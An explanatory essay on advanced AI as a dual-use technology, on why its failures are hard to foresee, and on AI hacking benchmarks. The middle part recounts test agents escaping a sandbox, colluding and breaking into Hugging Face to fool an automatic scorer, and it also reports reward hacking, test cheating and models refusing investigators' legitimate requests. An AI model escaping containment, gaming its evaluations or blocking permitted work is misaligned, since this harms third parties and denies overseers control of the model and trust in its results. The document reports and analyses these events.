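# Advanced AI as a dual-use technology, and how to prepare when risks such as hacking are uncertain

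## What is a dual-use technology, and is advanced AI one?

A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends or, in an older sense, both civilian and military ones. Nuclear fission, rocketry and much of modern biology are familiar examples, and governments have spent decades trying to keep the benefits of each while limiting the damage. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a more recent example. Systems that write software, summarise research and help to find medicines can also help people commit fraud, break into computers or look for poisons, and they can cause unintended harm. A government can ban a technology that has only harmful uses and leave alone one that has only good uses, but a dual-use technology calls for finer choices, which people usually have to make before they know how large the danger is.

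### Two senses of the term

Export law uses the term in its older sense. MIT MIx's *Dual-Use Readiness Model* reports that US rules apply it to items that have civilian applications and also a potential use in terrorism, war or weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear fission is the standard example. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can keep enriching it until it is usable in a bomb, with mostly the same equipment and steps. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was designed with this overlap in mind. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, keep the right to civilian nuclear power, and let inspectors check that no material is diverted from civilian use.

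In the newer sense, a dual-use technology is one that can bring both benefit and harm, whoever is responsible. A contributor to *Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces this sense to a 2001 Australian study in which researchers inadvertently made a mousepox virus with a lethality of 100%. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, so the result might also interest someone planning mass murder.

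Whether a technology is civilian or military doesn't determine whether it is harmful. The same contributor points out that a highly lethal virus makes a poor weapon for an army because nobody can control it after release, though a cult like Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, might accept that. A drug that treats post-traumatic stress in soldiers is military and plainly good. The distinction also affects policy. In reports from 2004 and 2017, the US National Academies rejected export controls, the classic instrument for civil-military goods, as a way to govern risky research in the life sciences. For AI, it is more useful to define "dual-use" by benefit and harm, since much of the harm that worries people would come from criminals or from no particular actor.

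### What "advanced AI" refers to

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, which means models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, unlike a chess program, which performs only one. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

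Developers make such a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of simple calculating units and adjusting the strengths of the connections between them, called "weights", until the outputs are good. The finished model is a large file of numbers. Some companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. The maker cannot recall a published model or control its use. Bengio and colleagues note that users can also remove its safeguards more easily.

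An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human supervision. An agent asked to repair a program, for example, opens the files, changes some lines, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. Unlike a chatbot, whose mistakes have no effect until someone acts on them, an agent may act on its own mistake before anyone sees it.

### Is AI a general-purpose technology?

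Economists call a few inventions, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, general-purpose technologies. By the usual definition, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in 1995, such a technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Those inventions then make the technology worth improving again. Brookings' *Generative AI at the crossroads* gives the example of the electric dynamo, which led to new goods, more efficient processes and reorganised businesses.

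*AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that AI satisfies all three conditions. The evidence is better for some than for others.

There is little doubt now that advanced AI is broadly used. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by late 2025. In some countries, that was more than half the population, though the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Bresnahan was more reserved in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), where he observed that the early commercial uses of AI were extremely profitable but narrow, and that AI would need new innovations before it became general-purpose across many sectors. Models that take instructions in ordinary language and can work on both contracts and chemistry without being rebuilt seem to be a large part of what was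 missing.

AI agents are also clearly improving. At the end of 2025, they could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The models of 2026 have well exceeded that.

Of the marks of a general-purpose technology, further invention has the least evidence so far because it takes years to appear. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) matched the AI capabilities of Chinese listed companies with patent records, job advertisements and regional policies. Companies got significantly more innovation and productivity from their AI investments where the technology of their field was ready for AI. This is what one would expect of a general-purpose technology, whose value depends on what others build around it, and it helps explain why many firms have seen disappointing returns on their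 AI investments. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) call the evidence that generative AI is a general-purpose technology "suggestive". They think it may also belong to a class of inventions that make research itself more efficient, as the compound microscope did.

AI clearly has two of the marks and is probably acquiring the third. Breadth is the most important mark for anyone worried about harm, because each new use brings its own ways to fail, and any restriction on the whole technology also affects everyone who uses it well.

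### One capability, two uses

Computer security shows most clearly why a technology's benefits and harms are hard to separate. A vulnerability is a security flaw in software. For example, a program might reserve space for a hundred characters but never check whether someone has sent more. An exploit is a working method of abusing the flaw, and a patch is an update that removes it.

Suppose that a model searches the code of a web browser for such flaws. It has to work out what the programmer took for granted, think of an input that breaks the assumption, and run the program on that input to see whether it fails. Attackers and defenders both need all of these steps. Defenders have to confirm the failure because the people who maintain software have little time for false alarms. The work differs only after that, when a defender writes a patch and an attacker develops the failure into an exploit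 that gives control of the machine. Even then there is overlap, because defenders also write exploits to find out which flaws are serious and to carry out penetration tests, in which experts attack a system with its owner's permission.

Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is an example of this overlap. Its hacking skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, although Anthropic had not trained it specifically to hack. The same improvements made it better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to.

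The same skill has already helped defenders fix flaws that attackers could have used if they had found them first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw had survived for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without catching it. The maintainers have patched both. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Mozilla shipped 271 fixes for flaws found with the model in a single release of its Firefox browser in April 2026, more than twenty times its monthly average.

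The Government Accountability Office, which audits for the US Congress, also describes AI in cybersecurity as dual-use on the cover of *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). The report describes attackers who use agents to run several stages of an attack and defenders who use generative AI to search source code for vulnerabilities. The civil-military sense of the term applies too, since Anthropic, a commercial company, has discussed the offensive and defensive abilities of its general-purpose model Mythos Preview with US officials.

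### A case from drug discovery

The overlap predates today's frontier models and extends beyond computing. Pharmaceutical researchers use AI to predict which of millions of chemical compounds are likely to act on a chosen target in the body, so they don't have to test each one in a laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* reviews this work and includes such virtual screening among the ways AI shortens drug development. This kind of software scores candidate molecules against whatever criteria its users set, which normally include avoiding toxicity.

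Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that looks for treatments for rare diseases, was invited to speak at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats. Its researchers wondered what would happen if they set their drug-discovery software to look for toxic substances. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the software proposed 40,000 substances in under six hours on an ordinary computer. Some were known chemical weapons. Many were new, and the software rated a number of them as more toxic than VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents. The researchers, who published an account in 2022, were struck by how closely the exercise resembled their daily work. They had used the same software to design possible medicines that act on the same protein as VX. They did not make or test any of the proposed substances.

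The extent of the danger this revealed is debatable. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice, and that regulation could be premature without evidence that the software would really help someone build a weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that a rapid supply of candidates could still speed up the process. Both could be right. A list of molecules is far from a weapon, because someone must still make the substance, keep it stable and deliver it, and the study tested none of those steps. It showed only that a tool for avoiding poisons contains most of what is needed to look for them, and that adapting it to do so took very little work.

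### Three families of risk

Misuse is only part of what can go wrong. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three families.

- **Malicious use** is deliberate harm. Criminals already use AI to produce material for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images of real people. Individual cases are well documented, but nobody has good figures on how common they are.
- **Malfunctions** happen when a system fails to do what its developer or user intended. An agent may produce flawed code, for example, and put it into service before anyone has looked. The extreme case is a loss of control, in which a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. On the evidence up to the end of 2025, the review judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities for that but were improving in relevant ones.
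- **Systemic risks** come from widespread use across society, even where each system works as intended. Early studies found no effect on total employment but some signs of falling demand for people at the start of their careers in exposed occupations such as writing. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from the most capable models.)

Of the risks from advanced AI, the term "dual-use" properly covers only malicious use. It does not cover a clerk whose AI agent deletes the wrong records or an employer who hires fewer trainees, because neither intends harm. The label is therefore of limited use for planning. Screening users may keep a model away from thieves, but it will not prevent the model from failing when an honest person uses it.

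### If every tool is dual-use

A sceptic can fairly object that almost everything is dual-use, since a kitchen knife can kill and a car can carry a bomb. If the term applies equally well to a kitchen knife and a uranium centrifuge, it doesn't help anyone decide how to handle either, and calling AI dual-use only causes alarm.

This is a valid objection to a yes-or-no label, and scholars and export officials have narrowed the term with tests that would each exclude the bread knife. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of “Dual Use”*, found no generally accepted definition and proposed that classification should depend on whether people are actually able and willing to misuse a thing, since misuse is always possible. *Concept of Dual Use* argues for limiting the term to cases where the harmful purpose involves weapons or large-scale harm. The University of Manchester's *Who decides what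 is classed as dual use* explains that classification under British export rules depends only on technical specifications, whatever the buyer intends.

Dual use is better treated as a matter of degree, judged by the properties that make a technology's harmful uses hard to contain. One such property is the breadth of its uses. Nuclear technology has few uses, and inspectors can walk through a reactor without learning much about the rest of a country's industry. Political scientists who study arms control ask how deeply a technology is integrated into ordinary business and how easily an observer can tell its peaceful uses from its military ones. War on the Rocks applies these questions to biotechnology, where a fermenter may hold beer, vaccine or a biological agent, and the building around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. These problems, along with ordinary politics, help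 explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system. AI is at least as deeply integrated into ordinary business as biotechnology is.

AI is also easier to copy than nuclear weapons, each of which needs its own supply of scarce material. Developing a leading AI system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying it costs about as much as moving a large file. The expense of development therefore protects the public only until someone publishes or steals the model's weights. Until then, AI is easier to monitor than biology, because training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips in a known physical location.

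How fast AI spreads matters because laws, habits and defences take time to adjust. People have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. Abilities that first appear in one company's model also tend to appear in others. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected comparable hacking skills to spread before long, possibly to developers with no commitment to using them safely.

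The last property is how well harmful uses can be separated from good ones, which varies by capability. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for a nerve gas recipe, so a developer gives up very little by making its model refuse such requests. But thousands of people have a legitimate need to find flaws in software, and their requests may look identical to an attacker's. The difference lies in who owns the system being examined and what happens to the results, and often neither is clear from the request. Anthropic therefore decided to vet security professionals before giving them fuller access to its models' hacking abilities.

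Advanced AI is therefore a dual-use technology in both senses of the term, and far more so than most tools. It has a wider range of uses than fission and, once a model's weights are public, is much easier to copy. But "AI" is too broad a category for most decisions about what to allow. The same model can write an exploit, design a molecule and draft a letter, and these uses differ enormously in how much harm they make possible and how much good would be lost by restricting them.

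## Why are the failures of advanced AI hard to foresee?

The failures of advanced AI are hard to foresee for several separate reasons. An engineer can usually say how a bridge would fail, because the loads are known and someone chose each part for a purpose. The developers of advanced AI don't choose its abilities this way, and they have little control over the jobs people give it. The causes of failure can also act together, as they did in July 2026, when AI models being tested at one company broke into another company's systems.

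### Abilities that nobody planned

Developers train a frontier model to reach a target without specifying how. For example, they might reward the model whenever a program it writes works. Training then strengthens whatever abilities helped, whether or not the developers had them in mind. A model that gets better at finding bugs in its own code also gets better at finding them in other people's, which is roughly how Claude Mythos Preview became good at hacking without being specifically trained for it.

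Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add data and computing power. They are much worse at forecasting when it will manage a particular task, partly because small improvements in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long task. Suppose that a job takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the job in only 0.6% of attempts (0.95¹⁰⁰). At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. If developers counted only finished jobs, the ability would seem to appear almost suddenly, even though the underlying skill had improved steadily. These figures are only illustrative, since real agents can correct some of their mistakes, but breaking into a network also depends on getting many steps right.

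Training can also reward habits that developers would have forbidden if they had thought of them. OpenAI gave an example in an August 2026 technical report. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

### What tests cannot rule out

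A model that passes a fair test of some ability has that ability, but one that fails might have passed with different instructions, better tools or more time. Bengio and colleagues note that AI progress increasingly comes from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power on each answer. Users may therefore get more out of a model than its testers did. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon.

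Models may also behave differently when tested. According to the same review, it has become more common for them to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Cheating can also make a model look better than it is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found more attempts to cheat by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other publicly available model it had tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* reports that METR therefore considered the model's performance figures practically worthless.

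### Uses that no designer listed

Nobody can list all the ways people will use a general-purpose model, because anyone can give it a new job by typing a sentence, or connect it to a payment system that its maker has never seen. This makes its failures harder to foresee than those of an aircraft, whose maker can specify the speeds, heights and weights at which it may fly and then test the extremes.

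An AI system's success at one task also doesn't reliably predict its success at another. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of current systems "jagged" because a model that answers expert-level science questions may still miscount the objects in a picture. People learn whom to trust by assuming that someone who can do a hard task can also do an easy one, but that assumption often fails with AI.

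### Opponents who adapt

Insurers can estimate flood losses from a century of records, but records of past attacks are a weaker guide to future ones because criminals adapt to new defences. If a developer blocks one way of asking a model for help with an attack, criminals can reword the request, split it into innocent-looking pieces or switch to another model. Even a good forecast can turn out wrong because people act on it. A bank that expects an attack on its payroll system will secure that system, and the attackers will go elsewhere.

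### Normal accidents

Some accidents happen because several small faults combine, even when no one is attacking the system. In 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They misjudged how much water was in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

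The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly brings on the next, leaving little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to fix a problem. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare. He also warned that extra safety devices can add to the danger, since they are further parts that can interact.

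Some researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control dispute this. They found organisations that had run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents, thanks to constant training and staff who could halt an operation when something looked wrong. Groups of AI agents can easily have both of Perrow's properties, complexity and tight coupling, because they share files and passwords and act within seconds. But their operators may not train constantly or halt operations at signs of trouble, as an aircraft carrier's crew does.

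### Two dilemmas about timing

Poor foresight matters more because problems are often hard to fix once they appear. David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol is an example. Oil companies began selling it in the 1920s, and some doctors warned about it from the start, but strong evidence of what exhaust fumes did to children came only about half a century later. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to reverse.

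Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem they call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act early may waste effort on measures that don't work and are hard to remove. If governments wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

In Collingridge's dilemma, people who wait lose the power to control a technology because it becomes entrenched. The evidence dilemma is more about losing protection while waiting, which could happen even if a government kept full power to act later. It also puts more weight on the downsides of acting early, since a bad rule can become entrenched just as a bad technology can.

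The two dilemmas also differ in how knowledge develops. Collingridge assumed that understanding comes with time, even if it comes too late. With AI, a study may describe models that newer ones have already replaced. Faster testing and prompt reports of accidents would ease the evidence dilemma, but they would help with Collingridge's only if they came before people depended on the technology. For an open-weight model, some of the opportunity to act is lost on the day of release, because the weights can't be recalled.

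### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, its most advanced public model at the time, and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block help with cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. They ran the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate programs from everything outside it. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

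Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with its AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous system of unknown origin and said the company had reported it to the police. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alarm inside OpenAI's network led its staff to stolen credentials, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same event.

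Accounts of the discovery still differ. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had found the suspicious activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI's later timeline partly supports both accounts, since its alarm concerned its own network and the companies connected this to the attack only when they compared their findings.

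OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' purpose, that they had broken in to steal the answers to the test, also needed correcting. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents had mainly been looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they described the attack as unethical and outside the task, but they went ahead. The inquiry concentrated on a single week, and OpenAI could remove confidential details, although the investigators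 reported no unexplained removals that mattered to their conclusions.

The damage was modest for an intrusion of this depth. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be related to the tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. The agents had also used accounts at other companies and broken into OpenAI's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, such as passwords and keys.

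When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards unexpectedly blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff used an open-weight model on their own computers instead.

### Misuse by nobody

No criminal was involved in the attack on Hugging Face, and no employee asked for it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The incident would usually be classified as a malfunction, but for Hugging Face it was also a cyberattack, with stolen credentials and a police report. Its staff had to fight the attack before they knew who or what was behind it.

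The incident therefore blurred the distinction between malfunction and malicious use, which much planning relies on. The two differ in whether someone intended the harm, and the victim often can't tell. Screening users would not have helped, because the user was the developer. The target's defences worked the same way whatever the cause.

Experts disagreed over whether to call the agents "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the agents had done what they were asked to do and had cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. They differed mostly over the word, since neither believed the models had malicious goals of their own. The event was milder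 than a full loss of control because OpenAI could shut the models down once it found out, although that took more than a week.

Much of this fits Perrow's theory. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to a rare combination of some impossible test tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. The 198 tasks that no model has ever solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed with each other. Giving agents plenty of time was a sensible way to measure their limits, and a few faulty tasks in a large test are normally only a nuisance. The system was also tightly coupled. Once agents had shared a way into Hugging Face on 11 July, hundreds of others left their tasks and joined in.

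The weeks before the attack fit the theory less well, because there was time to act. In May, OpenAI staff had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. A security alert on 27 June was traced to the same group of tests, but the staff on duty decided there was no need to stop them. In early July, the agents' activity brought down a shared service. OpenAI closed the route they were using and resumed testing on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found another. Similarly, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, but the warning had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

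### What people could and could not have foreseen

People in the field had foreseen this kind of failure. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls it an open secret among developers that something like this would happen, and adds that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent it (Toner, 2026). Before it had identified the attacker, Hugging Face said the intrusion matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. The Stack found an even closer prediction by the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj. He told a conference on 1 July that excessive helpfulness might lead models to try to take over the machines they ran on, and explained how the company was strengthening its sandboxes against this.

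The general weak points were also familiar to security specialists, who have long worried about shared services, passwords left in public places and systems that nobody watches. People could also have guessed the kind of victim, since agents trying to cheat on a test will look wherever test materials are kept. OpenAI's investigation later found that some agents had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May.

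Nobody could have predicted in June, however, that several hundred agents would attack Hugging Face on the second weekend of July, or by what route. Bhardwaj's colleagues had prepared for almost exactly the right danger by strengthening the sandbox's boundary, but the agents got out through a supporting service they were allowed to use. Similarly, a seismologist can say which buildings will probably fall in an earthquake but not when it will come. People can use that knowledge to decide which buildings to reinforce, but not when to evacuate them.

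### Was it an ordinary security lapse?

A sceptic could argue that the Hugging Face hack was predictable because OpenAI ran dangerous software in a leaky environment and paid too little attention. California's complaint makes this argument, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", though no court has yet tested its allegations. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

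Considerable evidence supports the sceptical view. For *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) spoke to Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit safety in places such as nuclear power stations. Such sites often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet, and Khlaaf said that technology companies have a very different idea of what is safe. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because the company already knew what to look for when it made it, but the missed warnings still support the sceptical view.

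The techniques were not especially new. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, and recommends familiar measures such as isolating systems that run code and limiting each account's permissions. That advice is sound, but speed and autonomy matter a great deal. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said on WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that this was the most autonomy anyone had seen from a language model in a cyber operation. Joshua Saxe, who formerly worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, pointed out in Scientific American that companies had run tests like OpenAI's for years. The models had improved, so a lapse that was once harmless became serious.

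In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026), companies often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late. These incidents could mean that containment is very hard, or that the whole industry has poor habits, as Khlaaf's comparison suggests.

A later episode is more informative, if California's account of it is right. The state alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped from a sandbox during training and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until staff stepped in. The state also alleges that OpenAI agents were involved in incidents at other organisations, including Australian government websites.

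The sceptic is probably right that good practice would have helped in July. Stricter isolation, or someone with the authority to stop the tests in June, would very likely have prevented the attack or cut it short. That doesn't mean good practice can stop every failure of this kind. A laboratory test can be completely isolated, though this is less convenient, but most agents are useful because they can reach email, websites and other people's software. In September, better monitoring seems to have shortened the delay in noticing an escape from days to minutes without preventing the escape.

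## How much has AI raised the risk of hacking, and how well can anyone tell?

AI became much better at hacking in 2026, and criminals and spies now use it, but nobody can reliably estimate the extra damage. These claims rest on different kinds of evidence. Laboratory tests measure what a model can do under conditions the testers choose, investigators report what they catch attackers doing, and breach notices and insurance claims record some of the harm. Strong evidence of capability or use may be weak evidence of extra damage, because a model may be able to break into a company that no criminal ever uses it against, and criminals may use AI in thousands of attacks that would have succeeded without it.

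### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks built by experts. One of them, The Last Ones, requires an attack of 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

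These networks were easy targets because they were small, the model started with a foothold inside, and nobody defended them or reacted to alarms. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as cautioning in May that its results did not show how models would perform against defended company systems.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive research. It has separate networks for office staff, administrators and researchers, protects its internal traffic, and runs attack-detection software on its machines. The designers did not plant a route in for attackers. An agent starts without a login and has to obtain a scrambled copy of the password for the administrator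 account that controls the research computers.

On 1 December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardened cyber range, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, much less than a penetration tester charges for a day. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

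With ten attempts each, Mythos Preview's improvement from three successes to six could easily be luck. Twelve out of twelve is harder to explain that way. A model that succeeded three times in four would manage such a streak only about 3% of the time (0.75¹²). The result is therefore solid for this particular network, but several features of the test helped the models:

- A mistake in the set-up of a router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this a position of "assumed compromise".
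- The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, along with a Windows feature that protects stored passwords.
- The range had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond.
- The machines lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards.

Other differences from real life may have made the test harder than a real attack. Real networks contain forgotten machines and careless users, and a human attacker could have steered the agents or given them better tools. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. With its safeguards off and a foothold inside,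 one of the best models can probably take over a small, well-configured network that nobody is monitoring, and many small organisations don't monitor theirs.

### Turning known flaws into attacks

Attacking a network takes many skills. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, measures only the ability to turn a flaw into a working exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks built from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent then has two hours to run its own code on the target and read a secret it isn't authorized to see. A second AI system checks that the agent used the flaw it was given.

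In May 2026, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 15. For these runs, the researchers had switched off standard defences, such as placing a program's data at random locations in memory to make it harder for an attacker to find. They then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks each model had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21, so these defences, some of them decades old, stopped about 70% of Mythos Preview's exploits.

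The headline scores also understate what the models can do. Mythos Preview captured the secret in 69 further tasks by exploiting a different flaw from the one assigned, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. When given six hours per task instead of two, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks near the end of that time. But the researchers ran these tests with the companies' filters off. With OpenAI's usual filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any task.

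Newer scores are higher but hard to compare. In November, OpenAI reported 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, a model it trained for security work, and 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The rise from Mythos Preview's 17% in May to 48.5% in November is not a reliable measure of progress, because the test conditions must have changed between announcements. GPT-5.5 solved 13% of the tasks in the original study but scored about 26% in figures that Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported in June. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% in June, more than GPT-5.6 Cyber did in November, although The Hacker News (2026) had reported in August that GPT-5.6 Cyber was the better of the two on the same test. Scores from the same announcement are safer to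 compare, and in OpenAI's November figures GPT-6 Cyber solved about 50% more tasks than GPT-5.6 Cyber.

The measured gap between two models also depends on the test. On the JavaScript tasks in ExploitGym, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 38 to 27. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the same JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of those cases and GPT-5.5 in two, though the Mythos runs cost about twelve times as much. GAO found that experts have no widely accepted criteria for measuring generative AI's offensive or defensive abilities.

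None of this measures how well models find previously unknown flaws, and the early evidence of that ability was hard to judge. In May, Anthropic reported that companies using Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand flaws, but Aspen Digital notes that Anthropic did not release the underlying data. Security engineer Niels Provos also reproduced some of Mythos's discoveries with older Claude models by giving them a good "harness", the software that supplies a model with tools and memory.

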